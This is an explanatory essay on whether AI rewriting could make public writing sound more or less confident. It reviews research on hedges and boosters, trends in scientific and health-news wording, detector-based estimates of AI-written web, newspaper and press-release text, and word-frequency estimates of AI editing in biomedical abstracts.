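# Could AI rewriting change how confident public writing sounds?

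## Defining the question: what it means for text to sound confident

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. It depends on small choices of wording. "X may cause Y", "X causes Y" and "X clearly causes Y" all describe the same effect, but each gives readers a different impression of how settled the matter is.

These choices matter more widely now because many people ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make their drafts clearer or smoother before they publish. A model can keep a "may", drop it, or add one. If models drop such words much more often than they add them, or the reverse, and enough published writing passes through them, public writing as a whole could come to sound more confident or more cautious. The changes could also cancel out, or fade.

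### Hedges, boosters and the plain statement

The "may" in the first version is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. The "clearly" in the third is a booster, which strengthens it. *Change of attitude?*, by the linguists Hyland and Jiang (2016), describes hedges as marking a statement as provisional and leaving readers room to disagree, and boosters as removing that room.

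The middle version has neither a hedge nor a booster, so deleting a hedge makes a sentence firmer even if nobody adds a booster. Other wording can also soften a claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes among such wording verbs like "suggest" and "appear", and attributions like "according to". Cutting "according to the manufacturer" from a claim about a drug can change the claim's force as much as cutting "may".

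Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, had to read each hit in context to count these words accurately. "Show" is a booster in "the results show", but it doesn't express certainty in a maths test's instruction to "show all work". "Could" is a hedge only when it means "possibly", not when it means "was able to". They also separate hedges on claims ("might", "indicate") from hedges on numbers ("about", "approximately"), which matters for the trends below.

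An alternative is to grade whole claims. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, used a seven-point scale for statements about cause. It rises from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", near the bottom, through "linked to cancer risk", "might increase cancer risk" and "can increase cancer risk", to "drinking wine increases cancer risk" at the top. Ordinary readers, however, did not consistently rank "might", "linked to" and "associated with" against one another, according to Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. They did consistently rank "can cause" and an unqualified "causes" as stronger. Changing "is associated with" to "may cause" might therefore alter a linguist's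 count but make little difference to how confident the text sounds to the public.

### Sounding sure and being right

Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from both truth and calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence turn out true. Calibration can only be measured across many sentences, although each sentence can be true or false on its own.

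Suppose a health magazine prints a hundred sentences of the form "X may cause Y", and later research bears out ninety-five of them. The magazine understated its evidence, and an editor who struck out every "may" would have improved its calibration. If later research bears out only thirty, the same edits would have made its calibration worse. Which case applies depends on the evidence behind the claims, and the wording doesn't show how good that evidence is. For health news it is often poor. Bratton and colleagues cite a finding that later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, fail to confirm around half of the correlations behind causal claims in the media. Readers would surely take a plain "causes" to mean that the odds are better than even.

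So a rise in expressed certainty is not automatically a loss, and a fall is not automatically a gain in honesty.

### Baseline confidence

Readers judge a "may" against baseline confidence, the usual level of expressed certainty in that kind of text. Hyland and Jiang write that stance is always expressed "in relation to some set of expectations", and those expectations differ between fields. In their 2015 sample, electrical engineers used boosters about two-thirds more often than sociologists did, so a "clearly" that passes unnoticed in an engineering journal may sound pushy in a sociology one.

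In 2020, Oxford University Press published an analysis on its blog of about 1,000 articles from the sciences, mathematics, engineering and medicine. Half of the articles containing "might" used it just once or twice, and only 1% used it 21 times or more. A paper with two dozen would sound nervous to regular readers, whatever its evidence. As single hedges became more frequent in an article, doubled hedges such as "could indicate" increased even faster, which the post compares to people talking more loudly in a noisy restaurant. This result concerns rates within single articles, so it would be a guess to say that whole fields escalate their hedging in the same way.

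A change in how confidently most people write affects how readers interpret every writer. If most writers drop "may" from moderately supported claims, an author who keeps it will seem to doubt her own results. Readers will also learn less from "causes", because writers will use it whether their evidence is strong or moderate.

### What must hold for AI rewriting to move the baseline

Four conditions must all hold for AI rewriting to change how confident public writing sounds. First, enough newly published text of a given kind has to pass through a model, because people form their expectations of medical abstracts, for example, mostly by reading medical abstracts. The effect won't occur if AI editing stays rare, or if most authors ask only for spelling corrections and get nothing more.

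The edits also have to favor one direction. If a model raises certainty as often as it lowers it, average certainty can stay the same even when most of the sentences it edits change. Belem and colleagues found that, in rewriting tasks, most of the models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise certainty than to lower it. But a different model or request could favor lowering it, and if the public uses a mixture of both, there might be no net shift.

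Readers will see a model's more confident wording only if the author and any later reviewers leave it in. People reread what a model gives them, and co-authors, reviewers and editors may read it again. Any of them might put back a "may" that the model removed.

Lastly, the change needs a way to persist. Readers might adjust what they expect, other writers might copy the tone, or later models might learn it from their training data, the large collections of text used to train them. Otherwise, the shift lasts only as long as people keep using models that shift the tone in the same direction. But readers may keep their old expectations and writers their old habits, and developers can filter the data or correct the tone in post-training, the later stage in which they often use ratings of a model's answers to adjust its behaviour.

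Writers may have a motive to copy an assertive tone. In *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) analysed over 130,000 abstracts from *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*. Abstracts with about two more promotional words received 9–14% more citations a year. This is suggestive at most, because words like "unprecedented" express a finding's importance more than certainty about it, and better papers may use more of them.

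### Where the baseline stood before 2022

Scientific prose had been changing for decades when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Yao, Wei and Wang (2023), in *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, studied hedges in the full texts of research articles published in *Science* from 1997 to 2021 and found a significant decline. A Behind the Black blog post, *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*, repeats the figures from the journal's own news report. Across more than 2,600 articles, the rate of about 50 terms such as "could", "appear to" and "approximately" fell from 115.8 to 67.42 per 10,000 words, or about 40%. In a 4,000-word article, that is a drop from about 46 hedges to 27.

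Yao and colleagues suspect that the fall in hedges reflects a subtle form of self-promotion, and they cite its correlation with the growing positivity of academic language. This is weak evidence, since any two things that trend steadily for 25 years will correlate. The word list also includes "approximately", which qualifies a number. Its decline may reflect more precise measurement, as Hyland and Jiang suggest of similar words, so some of the fall in hedges may have little to do with how firmly scientists state their conclusions.

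Poole, Gnann and Hahn-Powell (2019), in *Epistemic stance and the construction of knowledge in science writing*, found a similar result in a narrower set of biochemistry texts. They collected 328 articles that all cite one 1972 paper on how bacteria swim towards or away from chemicals. Hedges became rarer and boosters more common between 1972 and 2017. This may simply reflect progress, since researchers ought to sound surer about a problem after 45 years of work on it. Millar and Batalo, in *Comparative analysis of epistemic stance in abstracts of published biomedical research*, studied a much broader set of texts, abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health from 1985 to 2020. "Appear", "seem" and "probably" declined while "likely" and "typically" rose. Hyland and Jiang's scheme counts "likely" as a hedge, so a simple tally of hedges would partly miss this move towards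 firmer ones.

The results are less consistent across disciplines. Hyland and Jiang compared 360 papers from four fields, and Yang and Guo compared 240 from four others. The table gives uses per 10,000 words in the first and last years of each comparison.

| Field | Source | Years | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied linguistics | Hyland and Jiang | 1965, 2015 | 201.1 → 128.6 | 107.7 → 67.0 |
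| Sociology | Hyland and Jiang | 1965, 2015 | 187.8 → 148.7 | 88.8 → 57.3 |
| Biology | Hyland and Jiang | 1965, 2015 | 130.2 → 148.4 | 76.3 → 51.7 |
| Electrical engineering | Hyland and Jiang | 1965, 2015 | 117.5 → 126.4 | 82.6 → 95.0 |
| Education | Yang and Guo | 1960, 2020 | 143.8 → 88.1 | 68.7 → 43.9 |
| History | Yang and Guo | 1960, 2020 | 132.6 → 84.3 | 89.7 → 58.6 |
| Mechanical engineering | Yang and Guo | 1960, 2020 | 126.7 → 78.1 | 99.4 → 92.9 |
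| Physics | Yang and Guo | 1960, 2020 | 117.9 → 70.6 | 89.9 → 84.0 |

Hedges fell in six fields and rose in two. Biology became more cautious, with more hedges and fewer boosters, unlike the chemotaxis articles. In education and history, hedges and boosters fell at roughly the same rate, leaving more plain statements such as "X causes Y". In physics and mechanical engineering, hedges fell while boosters held steady, and by 2020 boosters outnumbered hedges in both fields. The samples are small, with 20 or 30 articles per field and year, and the two teams used different word lists, so the direction of change in each row is more reliable than the exact figures.

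Press officers and journalists were also rewriting scientific claims long before language models did. Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a release as exaggerated when it went further than the paper. Among releases on correlational research, which can show that two things go together but usually not that one causes the other, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper. When a release did so, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists approve their universities' press releases, so there is reason to doubt that authors will catch a machine's overstatements.

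Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the causal result in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, using releases from 2014 and 2015. Of these releases, 27% made stronger causal claims than the papers they described. News stories also made stronger claims in 82% of cases when the release did, and in 16% when it did not. A parallel result about exaggerated health advice did not replicate, probably because the category is hard to define. For example, a sensible warning not to overindulge in chocolate counted as exaggeration if the paper had left it out. Neither team found that exaggerated releases got significantly more coverage, although a Dutch replication that Bratton and colleagues discuss found that they were 1.5 times more likely to be covered.

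By contrast, the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI, 2022) reported a large study by its own researchers in which journalists tended to temper scientific claims. The results may be compatible, since the British teams looked only at health stories and only for certain kinds of overstatement: advice, causal claims, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells. A story can overstate a causal claim while reporting other findings cautiously.

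Human overstatement can also fall. Bratton and colleagues found it in 28% of releases from the first half of 2014 and 13% from the first half of 2015, just after the original study had drawn wide attention to the problem. They used a stricter definition that counted only "can cause" and direct causal claims. The samples were small, and the rate in 2011 had been 19% on a similar definition, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high. The journal articles also contained overstatement. An estimated 40% of those reporting correlational evidence made causal claims, and a language model that preserved their wording exactly would repeat those claims.

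Earlier trends limit what we can conclude from a change after 2022. Hedges in *Science* fell by about two per 10,000 words a year between 1997 and 2021. If that trend had continued, the journal would have reached about 59 per 10,000 by 2025 even without AI. Physics may be a better test. In Yang and Guo's sample, most of the decline in hedging in physics came before 1990, with no significant change in the next thirty years, so a sudden drop there would be harder to attribute to an earlier trend.

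## Estimating how much web and news text AI has written or edited

AI rewriting can change how confident a given kind of writing usually sounds only if enough new text of that kind passes through a model. Writers rarely say whether they used one, so researchers rely on AI detectors, which are classifiers that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote or edited a text. Recent estimates range from about 1% of pages on university and government sites to about half of new articles on the web. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers sampled and how strong the evidence of AI use had to be before they counted a page.

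### From a sample to a share

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 490,000 English-language web pages for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August. They randomly sampled 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web about once a month. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login, so the sample leaves out much of what people write on social media.

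They then scored every page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated) with Open Pangram, a free model from Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection. The model's training method comes from Thai, Emi and colleagues' *EditLens* (2025) and teaches it to give higher scores to text that AI has edited more heavily.

Counting AI text with a detector requires choosing a cut-off score. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) explains that a higher cut-off produces fewer false positives (human texts flagged as AI) but more false negatives (AI texts the detector misses). Bestvater and colleagues counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, because that cut-off brought their results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores from the same model below 0.16 as human, from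 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and above 0.63 as AI-generated. A cut-off of 0.2 is near the bottom of the AI-edited range, so the count could easily include pages that a person wrote and a model then polished.

The last step is to correct for the detector's mistakes. Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost certainly human, so the share of old pages that a detector flags gives its false-positive rate. For Open Pangram on Pew Research Center's sample, this was around 1%. To find the detection rate, researchers have models write texts and count how many the detector flags. The flagged pages are then a mixture of AI pages caught and human pages flagged by mistake:

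flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, which Elazar and Antoniak's *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies to AI detectors:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of pages in July 2026 and did not correct that figure for detection errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model detected 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts. That rate excludes texts resembling the model's training data, which would have raised it to 89.9%. With a detection rate of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the corrected share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.725 − 0.01), or 12.6%. In a sample of 10,000 pages, about 1,259 would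 involve AI. The detector would flag 913 of them and wrongly flag 87 of the 8,741 human pages, for a total of 1,000. This correction is rough because the two teams used different cut-offs and lightly edited pages are probably harder to detect than generated ones.

Correcting a detector's results matters most where its errors are large. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022 as written or edited by AI, even though ChatGPT did not exist yet. These false alarms clustered on particular websites, so the detector may have been reacting to page templates.

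Detection rates also go out of date as new models appear. When Pangram released version 3.3 of its commercial detector in 2026, it acknowledged that the previous version had labeled some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Detection rates also depend on the style of the text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors as they stood in June 2026. They missed at most 1% of passages that models wrote from a plain prompt. When the models imitated a particular author after seeing five of that author's passages, the detectors missed 10 to 18%, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing. A human draft polished by AI also keeps much of its author's style, so it may be hard to detect for the same reason.

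### Stock and flow

The 10% figure covers all the text now online, much of which people wrote years before ChatGPT. AI has a much larger part in newly published text. When Bestvater and colleagues kept only the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the flagged share in July 2026 was 35% instead of 10%.

The 35% figure pools more than three and a half years of pages, so the share among the newest pages could well be higher. But only 10 to 15% of the pages in a snapshot carry a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset. News articles and blog posts usually have dates, while shop listings and home pages often don't. If people use AI more for articles than for home pages, 35% is too high for new pages in general.

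AI's share of newly published text (the flow) matters more for baseline confidence, because regular readers base their expectations mostly on recent articles. Its share of all text published so far (the stock) matters more to anyone who collects the whole archive, as developers do when they assemble training data.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, measured AI use in newly published web text more directly. They drew monthly samples covering August 2022 to May 2025 from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, using the earliest saved copy of each page. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words and scored that paragraph with a commercial version of Pangram. By mid-2025, Pangram classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT's release.

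*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the digital marketing agency Graphite, found a higher share in a narrower sample. It covers 55,400 English articles and listicles dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and counts an article only when most of it appears to involve AI. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, and correcting for their low error rates would move its latest figure, 49.9%, by only about 0.3 points. The agency suspects that growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search results.

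| Text | Measures | Source | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pages | Stock | Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 | 10% |
| English-only pages with at least 500 characters of main text | Stock | Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 | 32.8%, corrected |
| Dated English pages newer than ChatGPT | Recent stock | Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 | 35% |
| New English websites | Flow | Dolezal and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 35% |
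| New English articles and listicles | Flow | Graphite | Early 2026 | 49.9%, mostly AI text only |

The shares in the first two rows differ by more than a factor of three, although both teams used Open Pangram and sampled Common Crawl only a month apart. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text, which made up about 42% of all captures. But even if those pages never contained AI text, excluding them would raise the corrected 12.6% from the worked example only to about 22%. Different cut-offs probably explain some of the rest. The cut-off Visokay and colleagues used flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with around 1% for Pew Research Center's, which suggests that it was looser, although the two teams also extracted the text from each page differently. Because reasonable choices of method can triple an estimate, its trend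 over time is more reliable than its exact level.

Using 5.1 million pages in all languages, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. The overall share can keep rising even if Graphite is right that the share among new articles has levelled off, because new pages raise the average as long as they contain more AI text than old ones. The acceleration is harder to explain, but other kinds of page may be catching up with articles, or site owners may be using AI to rewrite old pages.

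### Which parts of the web

AI text is much more common on commercial sites than on institutional ones. In snapshots from the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages as AI text. Before ChatGPT, all four rates were about 1% or lower. Visokay and colleagues found higher rates in the same order, from 29.5% on .com to about 6% on .edu and .gov. The gap mostly remained when they compared pages of similar length, language and prominence.

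They also grouped sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most prominent group, which includes Wix, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% in the least prominent. The two least prominent groups, which include a Louisville dog-walking service, a German hair salon and a Swedish rabbit breeder, accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth since 2021.

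Pages on obscure topics, such as Swedish rabbits, get few readers, so the share of pages with AI text probably overstates its share of what people read. A separate Graphite study reports that articles generated primarily by AI mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT. If AI text began to sound more or less confident, the change could therefore show up in a random crawl well before most readers came across it.

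### Has the web changed along with the AI share?

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text: that as it spreads, the range of ideas shrinks, false claims multiply, the tone becomes more cheerful, pages link less to outside sources, writing becomes padded, and individual styles disappear. They measured each of these in every monthly sample and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text.

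Of the six correlations tested, only those for a narrower range of ideas (0.47) and a more cheerful tone (0.56) were statistically significant. Websites classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Yet in the accompanying survey, 83% of American respondents leaned towards agreeing that distinct writing styles are disappearing, and 75% leaned towards agreeing that they now encounter false information more often.

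A modest effect could easily go unnoticed in only 33 monthly samples, so the four null results are weak evidence that nothing changed. The two positive correlations could be coincidental, because the AI share rose through most of the period and would correlate with anything else that rose. The direct comparison between AI and other sites is more convincing, though commercial pages are more likely both to use AI and to sound cheerful.

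None of the six measures captures expressed certainty. A more cheerful web is not necessarily more confident, because a very positive sentence can still contain a hedge, as in "This supplement may transform your mornings."

### Newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as "mixed", meaning that some passages looked human and others looked like AI. False alarms can explain very little of this, since Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022.

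AI use is more common at smaller papers. The flagged share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones, which Russell and colleagues attribute to stricter editorial limits at the larger papers. By subject, the detector's average AI likelihood was highest for weather reports (27.7%), followed by science and technology (16.1%), while health averaged 11.7%. A weather report made from a template leaves little room for a change of tone, but in health news the difference between "linked to" and "causes" can affect what readers do.

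In the summer of 2025, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* as containing AI text, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the opinion writers flagged were guests, among whom politicians, executives and scientists used AI the most. Veteran columnists hardly used it. About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, which is equally consistent with guests having a model improve parts of their own drafts and with guests pasting in a paragraph that a model wrote from scratch.

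Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Only 12 of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed it. If a model makes an article sound more confident than its author was, readers usually have no label to alert them.

They also checked 100 AI-labelled and 100 human-labelled articles by hand for invented or incorrect claims, and found at least one in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the others. The web study did not find that false claims rose with the AI share, but it compared whole months in which most sites were still human-written, so a difference between individual articles would be hard to detect. If the newspaper result holds more widely, calibration could worsen even with no change in wording, because confident sentences would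 more often be wrong.

These figures are more than a year old. AI News Audit (2025), the same team's online tracker, added articles up to June 2026 and switched to a newer version of Pangram, but the announcement doesn't include an updated overall share. Given the trend elsewhere, 9% may be too low for newspapers today.

### Press releases

Some AI text reaches newspapers through their sources. Russell and colleagues describe a *Calexico Chronicle* article that the detector classed as human-written, except for a quotation about school gardens that looked AI-generated. Someone had probably sent the quotation to the reporter already written. Press releases supply a lot of such material, and the British studies of health news showed that journalists readily repeat a release's overstated causal claims.

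Aerts (2026) reports in *Half of Press Releases Now Use AI* that AI-generated text appeared in 48% of the English releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, in June 2026, up from 22% in August 2025. The article comes from Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector and so has a commercial interest in finding a lot of AI text, but it describes its sample of 178,672 releases in some detail. One marketing firm issued 2,265 of the releases, and the detector classed 97% of those as fully AI-generated. Banks and other established financial companies used AI much less than advertisers did.

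An estimate made without an AI detector makes the general scale plausible. According to a notice from Cell Press, Liang and colleagues used changes in word frequency to put the AI share of corporate press releases at nearly a quarter in 2024. Aerts argues that this method overestimates, which would make the later rise steeper. Neither figure covers the university releases in the British studies, so it is unclear whether health researchers' press offices use AI as heavily.

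### Generated text, edited text and a shared detector

The web-page studies by Bestvater and colleagues and by Dolezal and colleagues, the newspaper audit and the press-release figures share a source of error because they all depend on some version of the Pangram detector. Emi and Spero, who introduced the detector, are among the newspaper audit's authors. The company also gave free or subsidised access to Dolezal and colleagues and to Visokay and colleagues, though both teams state that it had no role in their research decisions.

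The greater concern is that related detectors tend to miss the same texts. Visokay and colleagues found that the newer Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those it caught. This weakens Pew Research Center's check of Open Pangram against a commercial version, because the check can't reveal texts that both miss. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because both flag few pages.

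Visokay and colleagues tried to get around this by adding Binoculars, an unrelated detector that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. But their analysis suggests that Binoculars did little better than chance on real web pages, so their result still depends mainly on Open Pangram. The best independent support comes from Graphite, which found the same rise and plateau with Pangram as with GPTZero and Copyleaks, detectors from two other companies.

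Even perfectly accurate AI detection would not show how much AI rewriting goes on, because the headline figures mostly combine text that a model wrote outright with text that a person wrote and a model then changed. Fully generated text may also affect how confident the web sounds, but it contains no human author's hedges, such as "may", for a model to remove. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* makes a similar complaint that a page someone wrote and then cleaned up with an AI tool counts the same as one that AI produced from start to finish.

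The "mixed" label helps a little in separating text that AI edited from text it wrote. It applied to 43% of the flagged newspaper articles and 75% of the flagged press releases, but Pangram detected AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of the web articles Graphite studied. If the 75% share held in June 2026, about 36% of that month's press releases were mixed. However, a human article with one pasted AI paragraph also counts as mixed, even if AI edited none of the human's text, and a human draft that a model reworded throughout may be labeled fully AI-generated. The mixed label is also less reliable than the fully AI-generated one. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, and GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels and accepted less confident verdicts.

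Newer tools are designed to measure editing directly. *MixDetect* (2026) scores a text word by word and measures separately how much of it a model edited and how heavily the model edited those parts. Multiplying the two gives an overall amount, so a light polish of a whole article can score the same as a complete rewrite of one paragraph. Running a tool like this on a sample of the web would come closer to showing how many authors' drafts a model has reworded. It would still have trouble with the smallest edits, because a detector has almost no evidence to use when a model only changes "may cause" to "causes" in one sentence of an article.

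## Using changes in word use to estimate AI editing in science

It is hard to detect AI use in one lightly edited abstract, but researchers publish more than a million biomedical abstracts a year, enough to measure even small changes in word use. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "crucial". By counting these words, researchers can estimate what share of a collection was processed by a model without judging any single paper. Estimates for biomedical abstracts rose from at least 13.5% in 2024 to 68% in December 2025, though part of that rise comes from a better method.

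### Excess vocabulary

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. Those studies compared the number of deaths with the number predicted from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues compared word frequencies in the same way, using 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Excess vocabulary means words that appear more often than their earlier trend predicts.

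For each word, they worked out the share of each year's abstracts that contained it at least once. They then projected the share they would expect in 2024, called q, from the two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect:

q = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word was becoming rarer, they counted its growth as zero, so that a word that stopped declining would not look like an excess. Finally, they subtracted q from p, the share they observed in 2024.

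Suppose a word appeared in 8.5% of abstracts in 2021 and 9% in 2022. If it kept rising by 0.5 percentage points a year, it would appear in 10% of abstracts in 2024. If it actually appears in 16%, the gap is 6 percentage points, so a sample of 1,000 abstracts has 60 more with the word than projected. If AI editing is the only reason for the gap, a model must have edited at least 60 of the 1,000 abstracts.

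The real number could be much higher. Models might have edited 200 of the 1,000 abstracts, with the word appearing in 40% of those and in 10% of the rest. Then 80 edited and 80 unedited abstracts would contain the word, which matches the observed total of 160. The gap is only 60 because 120 of the edited abstracts don't contain the word and another 20 would have contained it without editing. So p − q is a lower bound on the share of abstracts that AI edited. For the word "potential", the gap was 5.2 percentage points, so by this reasoning models edited at least 5.2% of abstracts in 2024.

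Combining words raises the bound, because a model that doesn't put "crucial" into an abstract may well put in "insights". Suppose 30% of unedited abstracts and 90% of edited ones contain at least one word from a set. In the same sample, 240 unedited and 180 edited abstracts would contain one, or 420 in total against an expected 300. The gap is 12 points, twice as large as for the single word. But if the set is so big that almost every unedited abstract already contains one of its words, the share has little room to rise.

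Kobak and colleagues tried two sets of words that did not overlap. A set of 291 rare words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a set of ten common words, including "additionally", "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. They averaged the two to get their estimate of at least 13.5% for 2024.

New research topics also make some words more common, as happened with "covid" and "pandemic" in 2020. But these words are mostly nouns, whereas the excess words of 2024 were nearly all style words. Of the 379 excess style words, 66% were verbs and 14% were adjectives. Ordinary changes in fashion are also an unlikely explanation, because no word had a gap above one percentage point in any year from 2013 to 2019.

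However, the method can't distinguish a model's edits from the writing of people who picked up the same words by reading them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) therefore calls the figure a "conditional lower bound". It is a minimum for the share of abstracts directly processed by AI only under certain assumptions. Under others, it supports only the weaker claim that at least that share of abstracts departs from the earlier trend in wording.

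### From a minimum to an estimate

Members of the same group later got closer to the true share by dividing the gap by 1 − q (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*). They do this because an edited abstract can add to the gap only if it would not have contained the words anyway. In the example with a set of words, 30% of the edited abstracts would have contained one regardless, so the 12-point gap reflects at most the other 70%. Dividing 0.12 by 0.70 gives 17%, much nearer to the true 20%. They apply the method to the word "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, so the tighter bound is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%.

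They then tried sets of different sizes, drawn from the 379 style words, and kept the one that gave the highest bound without too much statistical error. Nearly every text contained at least one word from this set. They assume that nearly every AI-edited text did too. If so, the bound is close to the true share and can serve as an estimate. When they tested this on simulated collections with a known AI share, the estimate was always within two percentage points of that share.

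For open-access papers in PubMed Central, an archive of full biomedical articles, the method estimates that AI edited 31% of abstracts in 2024, 53% in 2025 and 68% in December 2025 alone. For full papers, the estimates are 52%, 77% and 89%. A paper counts if a model edited any part of it, so these figures don't measure how much of the text AI wrote or reworded.

To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues also took random 255-word passages from each. In December 2025 they found signs of AI editing in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 67% from abstracts, but only 32% from methods sections. A methods section mostly describes what the researchers did, while the discussion and abstract interpret the results. The signs of AI editing were therefore most common where adding or removing a "may" matters most.

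These estimates are less secure than the simulation suggests, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the projection. In the comparison of countries, 95% of full papers from 2025 contained at least one word from a fixed set, and the resulting estimate of 68% implies an expected share of about 84% without AI editing. If the true share without AI editing were 88%, the estimate would fall to 58%. That could happen if scientists have started to use these words on their own, as early research on speech suggests people do. The estimate could also be too low, because a model that edits lightly may add none of the words. The general level is plausible, since over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley used language models for help with writing.

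Other recent studies report lower figures mainly because they use the plain gap. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies Kobak and colleagues' approach to engineering abstracts and estimates 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched full texts across all fields for telltale words and estimated the share at more than 10% for papers published in 2024.

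AI editing also varies widely between countries. In 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of it in 37% of full papers from countries where most people speak English natively and 72% of those from elsewhere. The figure was 28% for the UK and 85% for South Korea. Authors who write in a second language have more to gain from a model's help. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing a model's odd word choices, so the real difference may be smaller.

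### The mixture method

Both versions of the excess-vocabulary method lack one number, which is how often the words appear in AI-edited text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, get it by producing such text themselves. They treat a collection as a mixture of human and AI text, in which α is the AI share:

observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

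For the human part, they measured how often each word appeared in papers from 2020. For the AI part, they had a model reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then write full paragraphs from those outlines, which kept the subject matter the same while changing the style. They then chose the value of α that made the sentences in newer papers most probable.

With a single set of words, this method is equivalent to the Rogan–Gladen adjustment for AI detectors, with the words' rate in human text as the false-positive rate and their rate in AI text as the detection rate. In the example with 1,000 abstracts, (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) gives 20%. Liang and colleagues used the whole vocabulary instead. When they tested the method on mixtures with known AI shares of up to 25%, its estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points.

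The study covered 1.1 million papers published between January 2020 and September 2024. By the end of that period, the estimated AI share of abstracts in computer science preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review) was 22.5%. The estimate for November 2022 was 2.4%, almost certainly all false alarms.

| Text | Source | Period | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | 22.5% of sentences |
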